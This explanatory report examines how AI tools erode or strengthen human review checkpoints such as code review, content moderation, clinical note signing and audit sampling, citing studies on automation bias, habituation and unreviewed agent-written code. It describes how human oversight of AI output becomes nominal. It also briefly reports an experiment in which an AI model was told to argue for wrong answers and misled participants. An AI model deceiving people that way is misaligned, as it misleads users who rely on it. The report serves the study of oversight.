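# How human review changes when AI tools change the work being reviewed

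## What is a checkpoint, and how can AI tools change it?

Organisations usually have someone look over important work before they rely on it. A programmer reads a colleague's code, a moderator decides whether a reported post stays up, a doctor signs a note for a patient's record, and an auditor tests a company's accounts. People designed these checks for work done by other people at human speed. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now write code, draft notes and sort posts in far greater volume, and they also do some of the checking.

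A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where someone or something other than the producer can stop, change or question the work. An oversight institution is the set of people, rules, tools and records that an organisation or regulator uses to run its checkpoints.

### Four checkpoints

In software, the usual checkpoint is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Colleagues can review the change before anyone merges it into the main version. On GitHub, a website where programmers keep shared code, a project can require a set number of approvals and passing automated tests. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, people get an error message if they try to merge a change into a branch with these rules while a reviewer's objection is unresolved.

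On social platforms, posts that users report or software flags go into a moderation queue. A moderator compares each post with the platform's rules and leaves it up, limits its reach or takes it down. Posts are often public while they wait, so this checkpoint can stop harm from continuing but cannot always prevent it.

An AI tool can create a checkpoint where none existed. A clinical note, for example, records what a patient reported, what the clinician found and what should happen next. The clinician's signature makes the note part of the medical record and shows who is responsible for it. When clinicians wrote every word themselves, the signature was hardly a check, because they were signing their own work. Once software drafts the note, the clinician's role includes checking text they didn't write.

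Auditors seldom examine everything. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, defines sampling in its standard *AS 2315* as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account. In the standard's example, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000. If those 50 items contain overstatements of $3,000, the auditor projects $60,000 for the whole population and compares that figure with the most misstatement the auditor can accept in the account.

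Each checkpoint is part of a larger arrangement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a hospital where an AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. Radiologists review what the tool flags and decide on treatment. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, safety officers monitor the tool's accuracy for drift, and software stores the diagnoses for later inspection. Gaube and colleagues count the time available for review as part of the arrangement. This seems right, because a hospital that halves that time changes the checkpoint even if its rules stay the same.

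### What a check is for

The obvious job of code review is to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. But of the 570 review comments they sorted, only 78 (14%) concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 165 concerned readability, unused code and similar improvements. These counts don't measure the value of review, since one comment about a serious defect may be worth fifty about style, but they do suggest that reviewers catch fewer deep defects than their managers suppose. Programmers in the survey also rated finding defects as the review task that requires the most understanding of a change.

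A check can make people more careful before it takes place. One Microsoft manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to peers "drives a higher standard of coding", and thought the process mattered more than its result. In *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017), a software team reported after four months of mandatory review that the reviews reminded programmers that other people would see their code. Both accounts are testimony, and neither study measured how careful the same programmers would have been without review.

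Checks also spread knowledge. Of the 17 people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed, 16 brought up learning, although the interview guide had no question about it. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for researchers, better code and shared knowledge were the two most common reasons for valuing review. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) treats such benefits between colleagues as at risk when AI writes the code. The reviewer may still learn from the change, but there is no junior author to learn from the reviewer.

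Somebody also has to answer for the work. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) described code review as a way for a team to hold its members to a standard. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) points out that a tool can take over part of the judging but cannot bear responsibility. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) felt answerable to their team when peers reviewed their code, but mainly to their own professional standards when an AI did. For scientific peer review, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that accountability depends on whether the reviewer understands and can defend the verdict, which readers cannot tell from the written report alone.

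Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents, which write, run and repair code with little human direction, can now meet every goal of code review without a human reviewer and at lower cost. In this view, an agent that explains each change on demand spreads knowledge better than a busy colleague's comments. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some of the informal talk that spreads unwritten knowledge. Responsibility is not among the goals the paper examines, but Monperrus makes an exception for it by keeping human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. High-risk changes and new architecture would also still need human approval.

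### Coverage, depth, independence and the power to stop work

How well a check finds faults depends first on its coverage and depth. Coverage is the share of items the checker examines. Depth is how closely the checker reads each of those items, and so how likely they are to find a fault in it. Auditors have long distinguished the two. Sampling risk is the chance that the tested items misrepresent the rest. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, and under the PCAOB wording in force until 15 December 2026 it includes an auditor testing every transaction and still missing a material misstatement. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reveal a debt that the books omit, however many customers the auditor asks.

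A checker is independent to the extent that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the producer and of other checkers. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 20% do, and the second checker adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI writer and an AI reviewer from the same model family, which share training data and much else. Monperrus accepts that their blind spots may coincide and recommends using several agents, potentially built on different models. Independence can also be partial. The experiments in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguish independence of context, model, time and structure, and a reviewer can have one kind without another.

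The same problem arises with people, because a developer who instructs an agent and then approves its code is partly author and partly reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public GitHub projects and found that no one examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests except the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

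A checker who sees a fault must also be able to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists causal power (the ability to change the outcome) and epistemic access (knowing enough to judge when to change it) among the conditions for effective oversight. It links them to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues warn that without such power, an organisation creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

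The power to stop work often has exceptions. GitHub by default exempts administrators from the rules that protect a project's main code. If the reviewer who objected is unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the code can dismiss the objection. Since 2021, GitHub has also let projects require a pull request for every change, for tracking purposes, without requiring a review (*Require pull requests without requiring reviews*, 2021), so a pull request is no evidence that a second person looked at the change.

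### Five things that can happen to a check

When an organisation starts using AI tools, it may remove a check, so that items take effect unexamined. A check may also become nominal, meaning that the organisation still records it as done but it rarely finds or changes anything it should. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, and the ordinary records may not show it. Or software may replace the human checker, as Monperrus proposes for most routine changes to code.

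AI tools may also move the check earlier or later. An AI agent in a programmer's editor can flag a problem in a line of code before a pull request exists. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, favours early checks, telling managers to give priority to preventive controls. Moving the check later puts people further from individual items. In one form of this, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, staff study a system's results over many tasks and then retrain or redesign it. They can find patterns that are invisible in any one case, but individual faults will already have taken effect.

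A checkpoint can also grow stronger. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human-written code. Coverage improved, but the figures don't measure how closely people read the changes.

Replacement and hollowing-out can happen in the same company at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output of merged pull requests with AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, so software had taken over part of the checking. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to about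 21%. This drop is consistent with some of the remaining human review having become nominal, but it does not prove this, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting.

### Counting the faults that escape

An invented example shows how the pieces combine. A company makes 1,000 changes, of which 5% are faulty. People read 90% of the changes and find half of the faults in what they read. AI tools then triple the volume, coverage falls to 70%, and readers find only 30% of the faults in front of them. The company may add a software check that catches some share of what people miss. The number of faults that escape is

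escaped faults = N × p × (1 − c × d) × (1 − s)

where N is the number of changes, p the share that are faulty, c coverage, d the chance that a reader finds a fault in a change they read, and s the share of the missed faults that software catches.

| Situation | Changes | Faults | Escaped faults | Escaped per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 1,000 | 50 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| After, people only | 3,000 | 150 | 118.5 | 39.5 |
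| After, software catches 60% of the rest | 3,000 | 150 | 47.4 | 15.8 |
| After, software catches 20% of the rest | 3,000 | 150 | 94.8 | 31.6 |

In all three "after" rows, people catch 21% of all faults, down from 45%. The average change is still safer than before with the better software check, but riskier with the poorer one. It is about as safe as before when the software check catches about 30% of what people miss. How much people still scrutinise and how strong the whole system is therefore need to be assessed separately.

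The choice of measure also matters, since someone who has to repair every failure will care about the total number of faults that escape. Even with the better software, that total rises from 27.5 to 47.4 because there are three times as many changes. To keep it at 27.5, the software would have to catch about 77% of the faults that people miss.

Because s covers only the faults that people missed, it depends on whether the software tends to miss the same ones. Of the 118.5 faults that get past people in the example, 45 are in changes nobody read and 73.5 are in changes that someone read and passed. If the software catches 60% of the faults in the unread changes but only 20% of those a reader overlooked, because the same faults look correct to both, it stops 41.7 and 76.8 escape, or 25.6 per 1,000. Nearly all of the improvement is gone, but a test on the unread changes alone would still show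 a 60% catch rate.

Real organisations rarely know these quantities. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise as human review shrank, perhaps because the automated reviewers compensated. But He and colleagues caution that many defects and incidents don't lead to reversals, so the steady rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but cannot rule out a slow decline. The formula also counts only faults. The company in the example could reach 15.8 per 1,000 but have fewer people who understand its code.

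## Why do checks weaken without a decision to remove them?

### More items in the same hours

Suppose five reviewers each have two hours a day for checking, or 600 minutes in all. They can spend six minutes on each item when 100 arrive a day, but only two if AI tools raise that number to 300. Hiring ten more reviewers would restore the six minutes, but an organisation that bought the tools to save labour may be reluctant to spend the savings on checking.

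If the reviewers keep taking six minutes per item, they clear 100 items a day and the queue grows by 200. After a five-day week, 1,000 items are waiting, which is ten days' work even if nothing new arrives. Few organisations would put up with this for long, so the reviewers read faster, which reduces depth, or some items take effect unread, which reduces coverage.

When reviewers speed up, the time they spend examining each item can fall by more than average review times suggest. If a reviewer needs one minute to open an item and work out what it is for, a six-minute review leaves five minutes for examining it and a two-minute review leaves one. Reviewing three times as many items in the same total time therefore cuts the examination time for each by four-fifths.

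The pressure also starts before reviewers run out of hours, because items arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue model, items arrive at random and one reviewer takes six minutes on average to review each. An item waits 24 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nearly two hours at 95%. Colleagues start asking for quicker approvals while the team still has more hours available than the work requires.

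### Watching a system that usually works

Scrutiny can also fall when people have plenty of time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how this happens in industrial plants and on flight decks, where automation left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

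A classic remedy for inattention was to make the operator keep a log. Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", so such a log can easily be a check in name only.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Operators who no longer run the process also lose the skills they would need to take over.

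This argument is about control rooms, and only part of it applies to reviewing documents or code. A reviewer checks a stream of different items rather than watching a dial that hardly moves, so the half-hour limit may not apply. The point about logs applies more strongly, because clicking "approve" takes even less attention than copying a number.

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on it misuse. They wrote that how well people monitor automation depends partly on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how visible its current state is. They called neglect of automation disuse, which is commonly caused by false alarms. False alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 items are faulty, and a software checker flags nine of them along with 5% of the sound ones, reviewers see nine real warnings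 and about 50 false ones. A reviewer who gets into the habit of dismissing warnings will usually be right, but will sometimes dismiss a real fault.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed later experiments and traced two related failures to attention. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the work oneself. Both failures affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If they are right, a heavy workload leaves reviewers less time for each item and also makes them more likely to rely on the machine during that time.

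### Experiments with AI advice

Newer experiments have tested for the same bias with AI systems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and it is unclear how much of it is due to automation bias.

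In a later trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of six cases again contained errors. Half of the doctors saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the control group. This fits the view that attention was the problem, but the ratings came from three other AI models, so these doctors also had information that the control group lacked.

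Reviewers may also reject less when each rejection takes more effort, though this doesn't always make them less accurate. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than those who didn't. But their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

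The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A reviewer can therefore look diligent by correcting many small slips while missing most of the errors that require knowledge of the rules.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. Habituation, a fall in scrutiny as a reviewer sees more items of the same kind, would produce this pattern, but so would learning how to do the task. Shorter reviews are weak evidence of worse ones, because time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data. Slower participants did do somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences between people.

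The evidence for automation bias may exaggerate the problem because most of the people tested had little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. When studies did find bias in such experts, the evidence was much weaker.

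A trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. But similar notes do not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which seems a fair reading of these mixed results.

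### Faults that reviewers seldom see

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a laboratory version of baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Some laboratory misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance, so it was unclear how much the effect mattered in real work.

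Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough to keep cancer rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work but 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Because the cases were the same, harder images cannot explain the difference.

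A particular kind of fault can be rare even when faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This tendency to miss rare items has also proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

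All of this evidence comes from visual search, which is a different task from reading code or a contract. If the effect also applies to those tasks, a better AI tool will make its reviewers worse at finding the faults that remain. For example, if an improved tool cut the number of faulty items per 1,000 from 50 to 10, but the reviewers' miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, the number of faulty items they missed would fall from six to three. The organisation would be better off, but missed faults would fall by only half, while the tool's own faults would fall by 80%.

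### How an organisation gets used to it

Individual inattention does not explain why organisations with formal procedures and many capable people let checks weaken. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this at NASA, which lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. NASA had known for years about the problem that destroyed each shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets on flights before the Challenger disaster, and insulating foam had hit the shuttle on flights before the Columbia disaster.

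Vaughan calls the process normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and judged that the shuttle could fly. When the shuttle came back safely, they came to expect that amount of damage and judged the next case against the new expectation. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that the warnings were hard to read at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Damage outside the accepted range looked like a freak event, while damage that kept recurring came to look normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

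NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, was open to all and was meant to be adversarial, but its senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information. They therefore heard about the problem together with the team's finding that it was safe to fly. Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" the pattern instead of reversing it. Staff also took comfort from having followed every rule. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

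At NASA people followed the procedure while the standard behind it slipped, but people can also stop following the procedure itself. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. According to Princeton University Press's page for his book *Friendly Fire*, his explanation is practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People take a shortcut because the written rule doesn't suit the day's work, and when nothing goes wrong, they repeat it until it becomes normal. Other teams still assume that everyone follows the written rule, and the mismatch stays hidden until it matters. A review team could drift in the same way if its rules require people to compare each AI draft with its source, but they skip this when the queue is long and later stop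 doing it at all.

An organisation may also have reasons to leave such a gap alone. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, customers and professions expect them. These structures bring legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. When a structure would interfere with the work, the organisation separates it from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoids close inspection that would expose the difference. A company that advertises human review of everything its AI tools produce benefits from the claim even if the review is cursory, so it has little reason to check how thorough the review is.

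Outside auditors may not notice that a check has weakened. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how, as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. People then learned to produce records that auditors could examine, and verification became partly a comforting ritual. An auditor who confirms that every AI-drafted letter has a recorded approval learns little about the letters themselves.

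These works explain how a check can weaken, but not how often it happens, because Vaughan and Snook started with disasters and worked backwards. Many organisations must have relaxed a rule without harm, sometimes because the rule was a bad one, but people rarely write books about those cases.

### Who pays for a missed fault

Managers can see every day how many items a team has cleared, but a missed fault may surface months later, in another department or at a customer's office. By then, few people will trace it to a particular review. Similarly, at NASA, launching on schedule helped secure each year's funding from Congress, while the danger from the O-rings and the foam remained uncertain.

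Suppose the six-minute review described above catches one more fault in every 100 items than the two-minute review. If a missed fault takes 40 hours to repair, the extra four minutes of reading save an average of 24 minutes per item, six times the time they take. But if the reviewer's own team does only a tenth of the repair work, it saves just 2.4 minutes per item, less than the four it spends. A team that considers only its own workload will therefore read less, and its daily figures will improve.

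When consequences are late and distant, reviewers also lack the information they need to correct themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI model that had been told which answers to argue for. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, one they had been unsure about, 95% accepted the model's answer if it had been right all four times before, and 61% accepted it if the model had been wrong all four times. Feedback therefore made the students trust the wrong model less, but not nearly enough. This adjustment disappeared without feedback. Across the experiments, people who never learned the correct answers accepted 48% of the answers from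 a model that was always wrong and 38% from one that was always right.

Professionals know more about their own work than these students knew about the questions, and few workplace tools are instructed to mislead. Still, a reviewer who never hears how the items they approved turned out is closer to the group without feedback.

### When less scrutiny is the right response

Reviewers may be right to read less when the producer has become more reliable. If the tool in the example improves until the extra four minutes of reading catch one fault in 1,000 items instead of one in 100, the extra reading saves the organisation only 2.4 minutes per item. That is less than the four minutes it takes, which reviewers could spend on riskier work. The tendency to miss rare targets is also probably useful in most of life.

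Too little trust can also cause problems. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) contrast two cases. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

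Earned trust and complacency can look the same in the records, because reviewers raise fewer objections both when the tool makes fewer mistakes and when they have stopped noticing its mistakes. Other observations can help tell the two apart.

| Observation | Earned trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| When scrutiny fell | After reviewers had seen how approved items turned out | Before anyone had such a record |
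| Where reviewers spend their time | More on the kinds of item that the tool often gets wrong | Much the same on everything |
| What happens when the tool gets worse | Scrutiny rises again | Scrutiny stays low |
| Faults that surface later in approved items | Fewer per item than before | As many per item, or more |

An organisation can measure how much reviewers still find by adding known faults, called seeded errors, to the work. Missed seeded errors don't by themselves show that reviewers are checking too little, because a reviewer with good reason to read less will also miss some. The organisation also needs to know how many real faults the producer makes.

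On the first three observations, the experiments mostly point towards complacency. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the AI before they had seen how well it performed, and cut back only when they saw it fail. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. Their later answers were much the same whether the first three suggestions had all been right or all wrong, although nobody told them which. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people using a plain AI assistant checked its wrong answers no more than its right ones. When the assistant showed how uncertain it was about each answer as a whole, they reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. These tasks were brief, however, and people who use one tool in their own field for months have more opportunity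 to learn where it fails, if someone tells them when it does.

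## Do people still read the code that AI writes?

### Approval without comment before coding agents

Reviewers often approved code without comment before AI agents were writing much of it. According to Graphite's *prs merged after minimal review*, which uses data from January 2023 on, 49% of merged pull requests had an approval and no comments. Graphite sells code-review software and may benefit if review looks weak. But its figure matches the records of the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything before the company's push to use AI.

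Comments don't reliably show how carefully someone reviewed a change. A one-line fix may need none, and someone who comments on a variable's name may not have understood the rest of the code. But superficial reviews are hard to detect automatically, so *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) compared reviews with and without comments in five large projects, on the hypothesis that superficial reviews are more common among those without. (LGTM, for "looks good to me", is what reviewers often write when they approve.) Most research on AI-written code relies on similar traces, such as approvals, comments and waiting times, because GitHub doesn't record whether anyone read the code.

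### A company that tripled its pull requests

He et al. had the most detailed records, covering 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company set its target of doubling output within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average.

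The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed near half, so almost all of the fall in human review described earlier was in reviews with written comments.

| What a human reviewer did | Before, per 100 pull requests | After, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

People at the company commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no second person reviewed grew ninefold. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting, which suggests that most of the extra work went into quick approvals.

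He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools. They then compared this change with that of coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as a holiday or a new deadline. They estimated that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, less than the doubling in the raw figures.

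The same method cannot show why human review fell. Every developer got automated reviewers at about the same time, so there was no group without them to compare against. Human review could have fallen because of the extra volume of code, because AI wrote the code, or because the company decided to rely on automated reviewers, and the data cannot separate these causes.

Human review seems to have declined across the company whether or not AI wrote the code, so AI authorship alone does not seem to be the main cause. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-labeled ones were as likely to get human review as the others. After the target was set, the AI-labeled ones also got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

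Careful review didn't get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell in early 2026 because more pull requests merged without a human comment, some through automatic approval.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that reversed earlier work. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because lenient reviewers merge more. Reversals are better evidence, but many faults don't lead to one, including those that developers fix with a further change.

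Growth in volume also makes the share of reversals look better. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but their share fell because total pull requests per developer rose about 1.8-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is some reassurance about immediate faults, but it doesn't cover code that works now and will be hard for later developers to change.

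### The same reviewers over seven months

At this company, reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code as their workload grew. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individual reviewers change as they get used to AI-written code. The study used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub, and followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

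A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by how many agent-written changes the reviewer had already looked at, and divided them into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth, where reviewers had seen the fewest such changes, to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

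These figures compare the two extremes. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, and 28% approved less often.

Between January and June 2025, the approval rate in the same repositories rose from 30.7% to about 39% for agent-written changes but fell from 37.8% to 29.1% for human-written ones, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards all code. The gap was wider in July, but that month's figure for human-written code is based on only 207 reviews.

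Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose approval rate stayed stable commented about as much. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but keep inspecting the code as closely.

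But reviewers also raise fewer objections when the code improves, even if they read it just as closely. The two trends also overlap, because a reviewer who has no objections usually approves and writes little. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and all four of the agents they analysed separately received updates during 2025. Reviewers approved more agent-written changes without becoming more lenient towards human-written ones, as would be expected if the agents had improved.

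Two other results count somewhat against the explanation that the agents improved. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the calendar date, as it should have if the agents were getting better. However, these two effects are hard to separate because a person's review count rises over time and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. People who reviewed code from several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. It would be a coincidence if all three products had improved equally, but this comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

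The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the wait before anyone looks at the pull request, so the increase fits a growing backlog better than slower reading.

### Public projects that started reviewing agents' work

Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agent-written code increased. They sampled public GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and traced 2,860 of them up to February 2026. The share of merged agent-written changes without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written changes.

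Developers also began taking longer to merge agent-written pull requests. In May 2025, half of the ones they merged were merged within about 20 minutes, which leaves little time to read anything long carefully. By early 2026, the median was two to three hours, compared with about eight hours for human-written ones.

The typical project reviewed nearly all of its agent-written changes every month, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed code. Projects that skipped reviews seem to have been selective. They merged 69% of agent-written changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share merged without review varied less by type of work, from 8% to 14%.

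These coverage figures include pull requests that only the author looked at, and for agent-written code the author is the developer who launched the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who took part in each review. Over the whole period, an average of 34.5% of a project's agent-written changes had no human review. (This is higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it includes the early months and gives small projects as much weight as large ones.) In another 40.1%, only the developer who had launched the agent took part, and in the remaining 25.4%, somebody else did. For human-written changes, somebody other than the author took part in 48.0%.

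The comparison depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. If so, 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent human review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If not, the share for agent-written changes is 25.4%, about half the human rate.

For most purposes, it seems better not to count the developer as a reviewer. They chose the task, may have written the instructions and usually want the change to go in, so they may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the code should do. But a developer who reads an agent's code line by line is doing more of a review than one who rereads their own code. Whether the developer counts also affects the trend, because most of the increase over time came from more agent-written changes getting some review, while reviews that involved a second person grew much less.

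### How the choice of projects changes the result

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also used AIDev. They found that 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review. But the results depend heavily on the sample, and they were different in the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare AI-written and human-written code directly. The 61.4% figure alone therefore doesn't show that people care less about checking AI-written code.

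| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, repositories with both kinds | Human-written, repositories with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

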